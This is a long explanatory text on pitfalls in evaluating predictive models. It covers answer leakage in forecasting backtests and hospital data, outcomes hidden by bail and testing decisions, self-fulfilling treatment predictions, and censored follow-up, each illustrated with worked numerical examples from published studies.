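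An AI can sometimes work out the answer to a question just from knowing that the evaluator already has it. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If an evaluator gives an AI this question in 2025, the AI can deduce that the answer is no, because a yes could not be known until 2026. Similarly, if a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 already has an answer in early 2024, the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10 percent in another, required no forecasting for this reason.

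Some researchers write questions from old news articles, which adds another clue to the answer, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One dataset asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Probably no one would have asked that beforehand. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80 percent of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

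Search engines are another source of leakage. A researcher can tell a search engine to return only pages from before a certain date, but websites update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars or comments may mention recent news. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organization Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to January through September 2024, they got a page dated January 14 that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee didn't announce until October.

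A search engine can leak information even if every page has the right date, because it ranks old pages using what people later found important. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The AI's training data may also extend past the date its developer gives. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, normally answered as if its training data ended in October 2023. When the researchers told it that its knowledge ended in November 2023, it gave the correct date and place of a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents that month. This is only suggestive, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting and the model may have guessed from them.

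Earlier human forecasts or market prices are not leakage if a forecaster could have looked them up at the time, though an AI that copies them shows little skill of its own.

Paleka and colleagues argue that, because of these problems, nobody can tell how much of a good backtest result is due to forecasting ability. They do not claim to have shown that fixing the problems would lower any published score.

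### Measuring leakage in a backtest

The standard check for memorized answers is to compare a model's scores on events from before and after the end of its training data. If the model does much better on the earlier events, the evaluator suspects that it memorized them. Zhang and Stadie (2026) found in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check can raise false alarms. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training data ended, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions than on the later ones, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score relative to the human crowd.

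A model's training data goes out of date. If the data ends in June, it describes the situation in July better than the situation the following March, so the model's July forecasts should be more accurate than its March ones even if the data contains none of the answers.

The check can also miss leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate memorized answers from legitimate knowledge of recent events, however many questions the evaluator asks. If a model has an average Brier score of 0.12 on old questions, its score without leakage could be anywhere from 0.12 (if nothing leaked) to 1 (the worst possible).

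Small amounts of leakage can matter a great deal. Let $h$ be the forecast that a model would make honestly, $y$ the outcome (1 or 0), and $w$ how far the leaked information moves the forecast toward the truth, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The forecast becomes

$$p = (1-w)\,h + w\,y$$

and the Brier score becomes

$$(p-y)^2 = (1-w)^2\,(h-y)^2$$

Suppose the forecast without leakage would be 0.4, the event happened, and a vague memory of it moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7. The Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement from a perfect memory. The gain is largest for surprising events, where the forecast without leakage would have been far off. This calculation assumes that leaked information always moves the forecast toward the truth, which may not be true of a half-remembered news story.

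One way to estimate leakage is to compare a model's scores on cases from before and after the date its training data end. Forecasting ability should change gradually around that date, whereas memorized answers should stop there, so a sudden increase in errors is evidence of leakage.

Another method estimates leakage by comparing the model under test with an older model that cannot have seen any of the answers. Suppose that the average Brier score of the model under test is 0.12 on questions from before its training data end and 0.18 on later ones, while the older model scores 0.17 and 0.21 on the same questions. The older model's score worsened by 0.04 without any leakage. The score of the model under test worsened by 0.06, so the estimated leakage is the extra 0.02, and adding it to 0.12 gives a corrected score of 0.14 on the earlier questions. This works only if both models' scores would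 change by the same amount without leakage. If the older model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the method overestimates the leakage.

Zhang and Stadie tested their methods on pairs of models that were alike except for leaked answers planted in one of them. The methods detected the planted leakage, tracked its amount and found none in the clean models. Among leading commercial models, they found one sign of leakage concentrated at the end of the training data. In five others that had done better on earlier questions, they found no significant leakage at the dates they tested. The methods can miss small amounts, so these five may still have some leakage, but the results suggest that researchers don't have to discard every backtest.

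### Testing for leakage

The basic test for hospital data is to give the AI only what the record contained at the time of the prediction. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the hospital's system stored each item, because other dates can be misleading. For instance, staff mark some diagnoses as "present on admission", but they add the mark after assigning the codes. The evaluator should also feed in the data bit by bit, as it would arrive in real use. Duke's team missed the leak when it tested the model on a later group of patients, because it gave the model each record all at once.

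A frozen record can still contain the doctors' suspicions. Yang and colleagues explain that checks based on timestamps cannot detect this, because an order placed at 2:00 was available to a model making a prediction at 2:15. Removing the orders may not be enough, since a worried doctor or nurse may also measure a patient's blood pressure more often. They cite research on about 42.9 million hospital stays, which found that models using only administrative data and records of staff activity did almost as well as published models using full records.

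The evaluator can therefore also cut the record at the first sign that a doctor has recognized the problem, as Kamran and colleagues did. This catches much of what a frozen record misses, but not a suspicion that nobody wrote down. The cut can also come too early if the hospital routinely orders a lactate test for everyone. Yang and colleagues advise evaluators to choose the sign in advance and repeat the evaluation with other reasonable choices.

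Removing notes that leak the answer can also remove useful information. *From Sentiment to Signal*, which discusses AI that reads clinical notes, recommends reporting results without the last 24 and 48 hours of each stay, because notes about comfort care reflect a decision that doctors have already made. But for patients who die, a meaningful mismatch between the notes and the patient's physical condition is most likely in those last hours.

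To support a claim that an AI recognized a problem before the doctors did, Yang and colleagues suggest checking when the problem first became recognizable. Experts could do this by reviewing the frozen record at several points in time without knowing what happened next. This would use expert judgment to check that an outcome score does not just measure agreement with experts. Yang and colleagues have not tried the procedure on patient data.

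Asking only about future events is the best protection against memorized answers, unreliable search dates and revealing questions. Paleka and colleagues recommend it for final tests of a forecasting system. For backtests, they suggest using only questions that the evaluator could have confirmed the answer to by now, whatever that answer turned out to be. This would rule out the questions about the queen and Sudan. A silent trial in a hospital also tests the AI on outcomes that haven't happened yet.

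Live testing can leak answers too. If a result is settled but not yet announced, an AI with a search engine may only need to find it. In a silent trial, doctors' orders appear in the record before the outcome does, so the model can still repeat the doctors' suspicions. Live testing also brings back the delay that led researchers to use backtesting.

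## When the decision hides or changes the outcome

An evaluator who avoids leakage and waits as long as necessary may still never see some outcomes, such as whether a detained defendant would have missed court, or what a biopsy would have found in a patient who never had one. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of the 700 fail to appear in court, a failure rate of 20 percent. An AI would also release 700, but not quite the same ones:

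| | Defendants | Failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Judges and AI both release | 600 | 90 |
| Only the judges release | 100 | 50 |
| Only the AI releases | 100 | Unknown |
| Judges and AI both detain | 200 | Unknown |

An evaluator who scored the AI only on the 600 defendants with known outcomes would get a failure rate of 15 percent and might conclude that the AI is better than the judges. But the AI would also release 100 people whom the judges detained. If none of them failed to appear, the AI's failure rate would be 90/700, or 12.9 percent. If all of them did, it would be 190/700, or 27.1 percent. The AI avoids 50 failures by detaining 100 people whom the judges released, so its failure rate is lower than the judges' only if fewer than 50 of the 100 people it would release in their place would fail to appear.

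More data of the same kind would not narrow this range. With a million defendants in the same proportions, the AI's failure rate would still be between 12.9 and 27.1 percent. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the width of the range depends on the share of cases that people refused and the AI would accept.

The problem affects only one kind of disagreement. D'Amour encountered it as a graduate student, while advising a company that wanted to use machine learning to approve small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, the company could check whether the borrower repaid. It couldn't check this for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have approved, because those loans were never made.

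### Similar defendants and lenient judges

The simplest remedy is *imputation*, which assigns each detained defendant the failure rate of released defendants with similar records. If that rate is 20 percent for the 100 defendants whose outcomes are unseen, the AI's failure rate is 110/700, or 15.7 percent, which is lower than the judges' rate.

Imputation assumes that detained and released defendants with the same recorded characteristics would behave the same way, but judges may know things that the records don't show. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which judges detain every young defendant with a gang tattoo, a strong sign of risk that the records omit. Imputation therefore gives all young defendants the failure rate of those without tattoos, so an AI that released all of them would look much safer than it is.

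Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced *contraction*, a way to compare an AI with judges without guessing what detained defendants would have done. Evaluators start with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, use the AI to choose which of them to detain as well, and compare the result with the decisions of stricter judges.

For example, suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. The evaluator removes the ten people the AI rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90. The remaining 80 were all free before trial, so the evaluator knows how many failed to appear. If 12 of them failed to appear and 16 of the strict judge's 80 did, the AI chose its ten additional detentions better than the strict judge did.

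The comparison is fair only if the two judges handle similar defendants. The lenient judge must also not be unusually good at spotting risks that the records omit, because the AI would then get credit for that judge's skill. Contraction tests the AI only on detaining more people, so it cannot show what would happen if the AI released the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained.

### Bail decisions in New York

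Kleinberg and colleagues used both methods on arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Judges made pretrial decisions about 758,027 defendants and released 73.6 percent of those the researchers analyzed. Of those released, 15.2 percent failed to appear in court. Failure to appear was the main outcome because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight.

The researchers trained a model on released defendants, and its AUROC on other released defendants was 0.707. They point out that this number does not show whether the model could improve on judges. Even a model with a much higher AUROC would be no help if judges ranked defendants perfectly, while a weak model could be useful if they released people at random.

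Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear. These releases may have been mistakes, or the judges may have recognized the risk and decided that it didn't justify jail. Contraction can help distinguish these explanations, because a judge who detains people only when the risk is high should still detain the riskiest first.

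In New York, which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day. The researchers compared judges within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and found no systematic relationship between a judge's leniency and defendants' recorded characteristics. They sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer.

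The second group's additional detentions reduced failures to appear by 9.9 percent compared with the most lenient group. Using the model, these judges could have achieved the same reduction by detaining an additional 2.8 percent of defendants, or a 20.1 percent reduction by detaining as many people as they did. They could have chosen all of their additional detainees from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that 12 percent.

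The researchers also checked whether the most lenient judges were unusually skilled. If they were, the people they released should have been safer than people with similar records whom stricter judges released. A model trained only on the lenient judges' releases would have underestimated failures among the stricter judges' releases, but its predictions were about right.

Kleinberg and colleagues had to impute outcomes to evaluate a policy in which the model chose whom to release as well as whom to detain. They estimate that this policy could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing failures to appear. For both estimates, they assume that judges would always follow the model.

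To test how much the estimates depended on imputation, the researchers assumed that everyone whom the most lenient judges detained would have failed to appear. If those judges released 80 percent of defendants at some level of predicted risk, for instance, the researchers counted the other 20 percent as failures. The model still produced 58.3 percent of the original reduction in failures to appear (a cut of about 14 percent) and 44.2 percent of the original reduction in jailing (a cut of about 19 percent). Much of the gain remained because most of it came from detaining risky people whom the judges had released, and those people's outcomes were known.

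Another result suggests that what judges see in the courtroom helps them less than one might expect. The researchers trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions from the records, without using outcomes, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists' ratings. This model did better than the judges, with roughly half the improvement of the model trained on outcomes. If the judges had been using unrecorded information well, a model without that information should have done worse than they did.

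The researchers found smaller gains than in New York when they used data on 151,461 people arrested for felonies in 40 large US counties between 1990 and 2009. The outcome in this data was either failure to appear or rearrest. The model could have reduced the rate of this outcome by 18.8 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by 24.5 percent without raising that rate. This evidence is weaker than the New York results because the data did not identify the judges, so the researchers could not use contraction.

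### What else judges may want

A model can prevent more missed court dates than judges do and still make decisions that the judges would reasonably reject. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem *omitted payoff bias*, which occurs when the score leaves out something the decision-maker values. They chose to study bail partly because the law gives judges a narrow task. In sentencing, a judge may also consider punishment and remorse, so a model that predicts reoffending better than the judge might not choose better sentences.

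New York judges, for example, might have been quietly trying to prevent violence. When the researchers used the model trained on missed court dates to choose whom to release, at the judges' release rate, estimated rearrests fell by 11.1 percent overall and by 13.3 percent for murder, rape and robbery. A model trained to predict those three crimes could have cut rearrests for them by 57.3 percent, and it also did better than the judges on missed court dates.

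Judges may also care about racial equality. Racial and ethnic minorities made up 88.9 percent of the jail population under the judges' decisions and 90.1 percent under the model's. The researchers then made the model stop detaining Black and Hispanic defendants once it had detained as many from each group as the judges had. This had almost no effect on the reduction in missed court dates. Other versions of the model led to both a lower minority share of the jail population and fewer missed court dates than the judges' decisions did.

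Another possible explanation is that judges set bail to keep risky defendants in jail but misjudged how much those defendants could pay. The researchers therefore looked at people whom judges had released without requiring any money. The riskiest 1 percent of this group failed to appear 59.2 percent of the time, so misjudged bail does not explain the result.

The data did not include employment or family circumstances, which judges might consider for reasons other than flight risk. To address this, Kleinberg and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those eight judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' decisions did. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already achieving their aims would have ignored the guidelines. This evidence is fairly weak,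 since a judge may follow official guidelines because they are easy to defend.

### Extrapolation and bounds

Because judges are assigned almost at random, researchers can also estimate what would happen if nobody were detained. Suppose that 10 percent of all defendants, including those in jail, fail to appear under judges who release 70 percent, 13 percent under judges who release 80 percent, and 16 percent under judges who release 90 percent. If the trend continues, 19 percent would fail to appear under a judge who released everyone. The weakness of this method is that no real judge releases everyone, so the estimate can't be checked.

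*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) used the near-random assignment of New York judges to correct algorithms for missing outcomes. The correction made the predictions more accurate and removed a form of discrimination that arises when an algorithm's inputs differ systematically between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released.

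An evaluator who doesn't want to rely on such assumptions can report a range instead. The range in the opening example, 12.9 to 27.1 percent, assumes nothing about the unseen 100. A modest assumption makes it much narrower. Suppose similar defendants who were released failed 20 percent of the time, and the evaluator assumes the unseen 100 would have failed at least that often but no more than twice as often. The AI's failure rate is then between 15.7 and 18.6 percent, below the judges' 20 percent.

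The evaluator can also work out how wrong the imputed outcomes would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, the defendants whose outcomes are unseen would have to fail at 2.5 times the rate of similar released defendants before the AI lost its advantage. People who know the courts can then debate whether judges are that good at spotting risks missing from the records.

Rambachan and colleagues warn in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) that evaluations are misleading if they ignore unrecorded factors that affect both the judge's decision and the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains ranges for certain error measures when judges have unrecorded information. To get exact values, it still has to assume that the recorded information accounts for which outcomes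 are missing.

A range can still show which system is better. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studies the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool that bases its scores on age and criminal history. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing decides whether to require cash bail or to release the person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The paper uses data from a trial in which the judge saw the tool's recommendation in randomly selected cases.

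In the 943 cases that the judge decided without the tool, it would have recommended cash bail for 195 people who received a signature bond, and a signature bond for 89 people who received cash bail. Nobody knows what those 89 would have done under a signature bond, but suppose the tool was right about all of them. If an unnecessary demand for bail counts as much as a missed court date, the tool would still have made more mistakes than the judge unless at least 53 of the 195 people (27 percent) missed court.

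Ben-Michael and colleagues used data from the whole trial and found that the tool alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge about who would miss court and who would commit a new violent crime. This was mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

These results do not contradict those from New York. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their model with judges at the same release rate. The Wisconsin tool, however, would have required cash bail in 36 percent of the 943 cases, while the judge required it in 25 percent. Some of the tool's mistakes may therefore come from a low threshold for bail rather than a poor ranking of defendants. The models also differed greatly, since the New York researchers trained theirs on hundreds of thousands of local cases.

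### Cases that experts always decide the same way

None of these remedies can show what would happen to people whom no judge releases. Suppose every judge in a city detains everyone accused of murder. Imputation then has no similar released defendants to draw on, and contraction starts from a group that contains no one accused of murder. Extrapolation would rely on the behavior of people accused of lesser crimes. Without further assumptions, the range of possible failure rates for murder defendants runs from zero to 100 percent.

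The missing condition is *positivity*, which means that every kind of case has some chance of receiving the action that reveals the outcome. If $x$ is what the records show about a defendant, positivity requires

$$P(\text{release} \mid x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x$$

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable. Experts find some people so easy to judge that they always make the decision that hides the outcome, so those people's outcomes never appear in the data. If judges detained every defendant of a certain kind, a sample of ten million cases would be no better than a sample of a thousand for predicting what those defendants would do if released.

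When judges all detain a certain kind of defendant, they may agree because the danger is obvious or because they are all making the same mistake. Outcome data cannot show which, because none of these defendants is released. An evaluator therefore has little evidence besides expert judgment for these cases, and some researchers treat the experts' consistency as evidence that they are right. A study that claims an AI is better than judges should report how many of the AI's releases involve kinds of defendants whom at least some judges release.

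### Patients who never get the test

Doctors' decisions about tests hide outcomes too. *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* (Obermeyer, 2023) describes the problem in US emergency departments, where up to 90 percent of tests for a blocked heart artery are wasted, yet missed heart attacks remain a leading cause of malpractice claims. An evaluator who looked only at tested patients could find the wasted tests but not the missed heart attacks.

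Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model to estimate each patient's probability of a heart attack and looked for cases where doctors' testing decisions didn't fit the risk. They used patients' later outcomes to judge whether the doctors had made mistakes or had information that the model lacked. Doctors tested many patients who were predictably at low risk and did not benefit, and failed to test some who were predictably at high risk.

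Some emergency department shifts test more patients than others. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used this variation as Kleinberg and colleagues had used lenient and strict judges, and the results supported their findings. They argue that financial incentives alone cannot easily explain why doctors test both too much and too little. The evidence suggests that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical signs of a heart attack, such as chest pain.

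Skipping a test does not prevent a heart attack in the way that jail prevents a defendant from missing court, so an untested patient's outcome can sometimes be observed. If the patient returns to the hospital or dies, the records may show it. The records are still incomplete, because a mild heart attack can go undiagnosed.

Obermeyer asks in his slides whether an AI for heart attacks should predict troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood) or a particular pattern on an electrocardiogram. Both come from tests, so an evaluator who uses either one as the outcome has no result for untested patients.

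Public health statistics can sometimes limit the possible rate of disease among untested patients. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) studied 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. About 51 percent had a mammogram over the next ten years, and about 3 percent of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. Based on national figures, the researchers assumed that 2 percent of all the women would develop breast cancer. The tested women account for about 1.5 percentage points of that (0.51 × 3). This leaves about 0.5 points for the untested 49 percent, so roughly 1 percent of them would develop breast cancer.

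That calculation gives only an average, but a model must identify which untested women are at high risk. The researchers therefore also assumed that certain characteristics affect whether a woman gets tested only by affecting her risk. In simulations, each assumption generally made the model's estimates more precise. An evaluator should check that the national figure applies to the people in the study, since volunteers for medical research may be healthier than average.

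### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Treatment causes a different problem, because the outcome is recorded but the prediction may have helped to cause or prevent it. Suppose an AI warns that a patient is likely to die of an infection. Doctors treat the patient, who survives, so the warning was correct but *self-defeating*, and it looks like a false alarm. The AI then predicts that another patient will die whatever anyone does, and doctors withhold treatment. The prediction looks right when the patient dies, but it was *self-fulfilling* if treatment would have worked.

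Each patient has two possible outcomes, one with treatment and one without, and the records can contain only one of them. When a treated patient survives, the record doesn't show whether the treatment worked or the patient would have survived without it. The missing outcome is counterfactual, like that of a detained defendant, but here the data look complete because each patient has a recorded outcome.

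Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a similar distinction for bail. Some people would commit a crime only if released, some would do so whatever the judge decided, and some never would. Cash bail prevents crime only in the first group. Identifying who belongs to that group requires stronger assumptions than the Wisconsin study made, so the study scored decisions only by what people would do under a signature bond.

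### Accurate predictions that do harm

A model can harm patients and, as a result, rank them more accurately by survival. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with radiotherapy for people in the last stage of cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital reserves it for the patients a model predicts will live longest. People with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so the model predicts a low chance of survival for them and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients who would benefit more.

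Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones. Six months later, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group are alive, so the model learns to predict survival rates of 70 and 50 percent. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the slow group, but only 30 of the fast group would survive without it. If the hospital starts treating only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 60 percent, the fast group goes untreated, and deaths in the same mix of 200 patients rise from 80 to 100.

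With only two groups, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Here sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumors, and specificity is the share of those who died who had fast-growing tumors:

$$\text{AUROC before} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{70}{120} + \tfrac{50}{80}\right) \approx 0.60 \qquad \text{AUROC after} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{70}{100} + \tfrac{70}{100}\right) = 0.70$$

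The AUROC rises because withdrawing a useful treatment from the patients with the worst prospects widens the gap between the two groups.

The opposite can happen when a model does good. Suppose that, without treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. Doctors start giving the high-risk group a drug that reduces the number from 40 to 15. The two groups are now harder to tell apart:

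| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy: deaths among 200 patients | 80 | 100 |
| Radiotherapy: AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Heart drug: heart attacks among 200 patients | 50 | 25 |
| Heart drug: AUROC | 0.70 | 0.56 |

A hospital that judged both models by AUROC would keep the one whose use caused 20 deaths and drop the one whose use prevented 25 heart attacks.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in a simple setting with two groups of patients, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and the mix of patients stays the same:

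| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with good prospects | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with good prospects | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The heart drug belongs in the first row and the radiotherapy in the last. AUROC also changes for other reasons, such as a different mix of patients, so a hospital could not rely on this table alone. But the table shows that nobody can interpret a change in AUROC without knowing how doctors treated patients before.

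The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with poor prospects from aggressive treatment that is unlikely to help. The score's accuracy is not evidence that withholding treatment is right for those patients, though it may be. In the researchers' simulations, harmful self-fulfilling predictions occurred with ordinary treatment effects, including effects that were similar in both groups, and AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

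### Calibration and retraining

A hospital might detect the harm by checking *calibration*, meaning whether events happen as often as the model predicts. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 50 percent survival for fast-growing tumors, but only 30 percent of those patients now survive. The model's average Brier score is 0.23 both before and after the change, because a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the patient survives, so the additional deaths don't affect the average.

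Poor calibration can also be a sign that a model has helped patients. The heart model predicts 40 heart attacks in the high-risk group, but only 15 occur, because the drug works. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if using it doesn't change patients' outcomes. In that case, doctors either treat everyone as before or change treatment only for patients whose outcomes the change doesn't affect.

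In the radiotherapy example, retraining the model on recent data, the usual response to poor calibration, would make the problem harder to find. The new model would predict 30 percent survival for fast-growing tumors, and that prediction would be accurate for as long as the hospital refused to treat them. Its AUROC would remain 0.70 and its Brier score would improve to 0.21, even though 20 of every 200 patients would die unnecessarily.

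In a silent trial, nobody acts on the model's predictions, so they can't affect outcomes. The trial can show whether the model predicts survival correctly under the hospital's existing treatment policy, but not whether patients would do better if doctors followed the model. In the radiotherapy example, a silent trial would show that the model is perfectly calibrated, but not that using it would harm patients.

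Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend that hospitals track changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes, as well as the accuracy of predictions, and run randomized trials where possible. They also recommend building models that predict what would happen under each treatment. For a patient with a fast-growing tumor, such a model would give a 50 percent chance of survival with radiotherapy and 30 percent without it. A hospital that had always treated everyone could not estimate survival without radiotherapy from its own records, because it would have no untreated patients.

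## Outcomes that have not arrived yet

An outcome can also be missing because not enough time has passed. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how many people are rearrested within two years of leaving prison, and has records on 100 people. Of these, 40 left at least two years ago. Police rearrested 6 of the 40 in their first year out and 6 more in their second. The other 60 left only one year ago, and police have rearrested 9 of them so far.

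For the remaining 51 people, the second year is still to come. This is *right censoring*, which means that observation ends before the event has occurred, though the event may still happen.

Counting everyone gives 21 rearrests among 100 people, or 21 percent. This is too low because it treats the 51 as if they had already completed their second year without a rearrest. Dropping the 51 but keeping the other nine recent releases gives 21 rearrests among 49 people, or 43 percent. This is too high because the only recent releases left in the data are the ones police rearrested.

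The *Kaplan-Meier estimate* takes each year separately and uses everyone the evaluator could observe during it. In the first year that means all 100 people, of whom 85 avoided rearrest. In the second year it means the 34 people from the older group who had got through the first, of whom 28 avoided rearrest again. The estimated chance of rearrest within two years is

$$1 - \frac{85}{100} \times \frac{28}{34} = 0.30$$

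With more exact dates, the evaluator multiplies one such fraction for each time at which an event occurred. If $d_j$ of the $n_j$ people still under observation have the event at time $u_j$, the estimated chance of getting past time $t$ without it is

$$S(t) = \prod_{u_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

### Censoring weights

Kaplan-Meier gives a rate for a whole group, but scoring an AI means comparing each person's forecast with that person's outcome. *Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* allow this by counting a known outcome more heavily if the evaluator was less likely to see it.

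In the example, the evaluator could observe everyone for the first year, so each of the 15 people rearrested that year has a weight of 1. Of the 85 people who were not rearrested that year, the evaluator could follow only 34, or 40 percent, into the second. Each of the 34 therefore has a weight of 1/0.4, or 2.5, and the other 51 have a weight of zero. The weights add up to 100, and the weighted rearrest rate is (15 + 6 × 2.5)/100, which is 30 percent again. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) points out that people like the 51 still affect the result indirectly, because the weights depend on how many of them there are.

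To put the weights into a Brier score, let $p_i$ be the forecast probability that person $i$ has the event by time $t$, $T_i$ the time of the event, and $G(u)$ the probability that a person is still under observation at time $u$. Then

$$\text{Brier}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{\text{event by } t} \frac{(1-p_i)^2}{G(T_i)} + \sum_{\text{no event by } t} \frac{p_i^2}{G(t)}\right]$$

Neither sum includes anyone whose observation ended before $t$ without an event. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) shows that censoring does not change the expected score, as long as $G$ is correct and never zero.

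The table shows how three models score on the 100 people. Each model predicts the same chance of rearrest within two years for everyone. The best score in each column is in bold.

| Forecast for everyone | The 51 counted as not rearrested | The 51 dropped | Censoring weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | **0.166** | 0.293 | 0.218 |
| 30% | 0.174 | 0.261 | **0.210** |
| 43% | 0.214 | **0.245** | 0.227 |

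An evaluator who takes either shortcut will prefer a model that makes the same mistake.

If the evaluator could follow only 1 percent of people to the end, each person followed would count as 100 people. Weights this large make the score unstable, so Kvamme and Borgan cap them, which makes the score steadier but slightly biased.

They also found a case in which the weights failed. One of their models, which predicted when customers of a music streaming service would cancel, was trained on data that left out customers whose follow-up was unfinished. Leaving them out should make the model overestimate cancellations, and more so over longer periods. Yet over long periods it had a better weighted Brier score than a model that handled censoring properly. Estimating the weights from each customer's characteristics mostly fixed this, but the biased model still scored better over the longest periods.

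Kvamme and Borgan's explanation is that a customer's characteristics can reveal when the customer joined, and therefore when follow-up will end. For a recent customer, the estimated chance of long follow-up is then close to zero, and the chance of seeing an early cancellation is close to one. The weights no longer correct for anything, so the calculation becomes the same as the shortcut that gave 43 percent.

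Their remedy is to score forecasts only for people whose follow-up was always going to last long enough. In the prison example, those are the 40 people released earlier. Police rearrested 12 of them, or 30 percent. The method needs no weights, but it discards the nine rearrests among people released recently. It also requires the evaluator to know when observation would have ended for each person, which is impossible if people drop out unpredictably.

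### When the people who leave are different

Kaplan-Meier assumes that the 51 people will do about as well in their second year as the 34 did. Censoring is *informative* if the end of a person's observation is related to their outcome in a way the records don't explain.

*Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2025) gives the example of a cancer study whose records omit tumor grade. Patients with advanced tumors relapse sooner and also drop out sooner. The patients who remain are healthier than those who left, so Kaplan-Meier, which assumes that dropout is unrelated to relapse, overestimates how long patients go without a relapse. The usual weights are wrong too, because they depend on the same assumption. If the study had recorded tumor grade, the evaluator could have estimated separate weights for each grade.

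Suppose the 51 people have twice the second-year rearrest rate of the 34. Police will then rearrest 18 of the 51, and the true two-year rate will be 39 percent, but both methods will still give 30 percent. An evaluator who assumes nothing about the 51 can conclude only that the rate is between 21 and 72 percent. As with detained defendants, more data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

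Lillelund and colleagues propose a Brier score that models how dropout and the event are related. They tested it on 12 datasets adapted so that the true event times were known. On average, its error was 12 to 16 percent smaller than that of the usual weighted score. The gain is modest, and the evaluator has to assume how strongly dropout and the event are related, which the censored records cannot confirm.

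### Results that come too late

An AI system may be obsolete before its outcomes arrive. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark in which AI models and people answer questions about future events, some of which resolve after ten years. The ten-year questions from 2024 will show how well GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could forecast, but few people will still need that information in 2034.

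Developers usually need answers long before outcomes arrive. FutureSearch (2026), a company whose forecasting bot does well in live tournaments, calls a live ranking "the slowest feedback loop in AI". It developed the bot mostly by backtesting, despite the risk of leakage.

The population may also change while the evaluator waits. In the prison example, second-year results come only from people who left at least two years ago. If prisons have since begun releasing people with more serious records, those results will predict the recent group's outcomes poorly. The censoring is then informative even though nobody dropped out. Scoring only the 40 earlier releases would give the right answer for that group but not for people leaving prison now.

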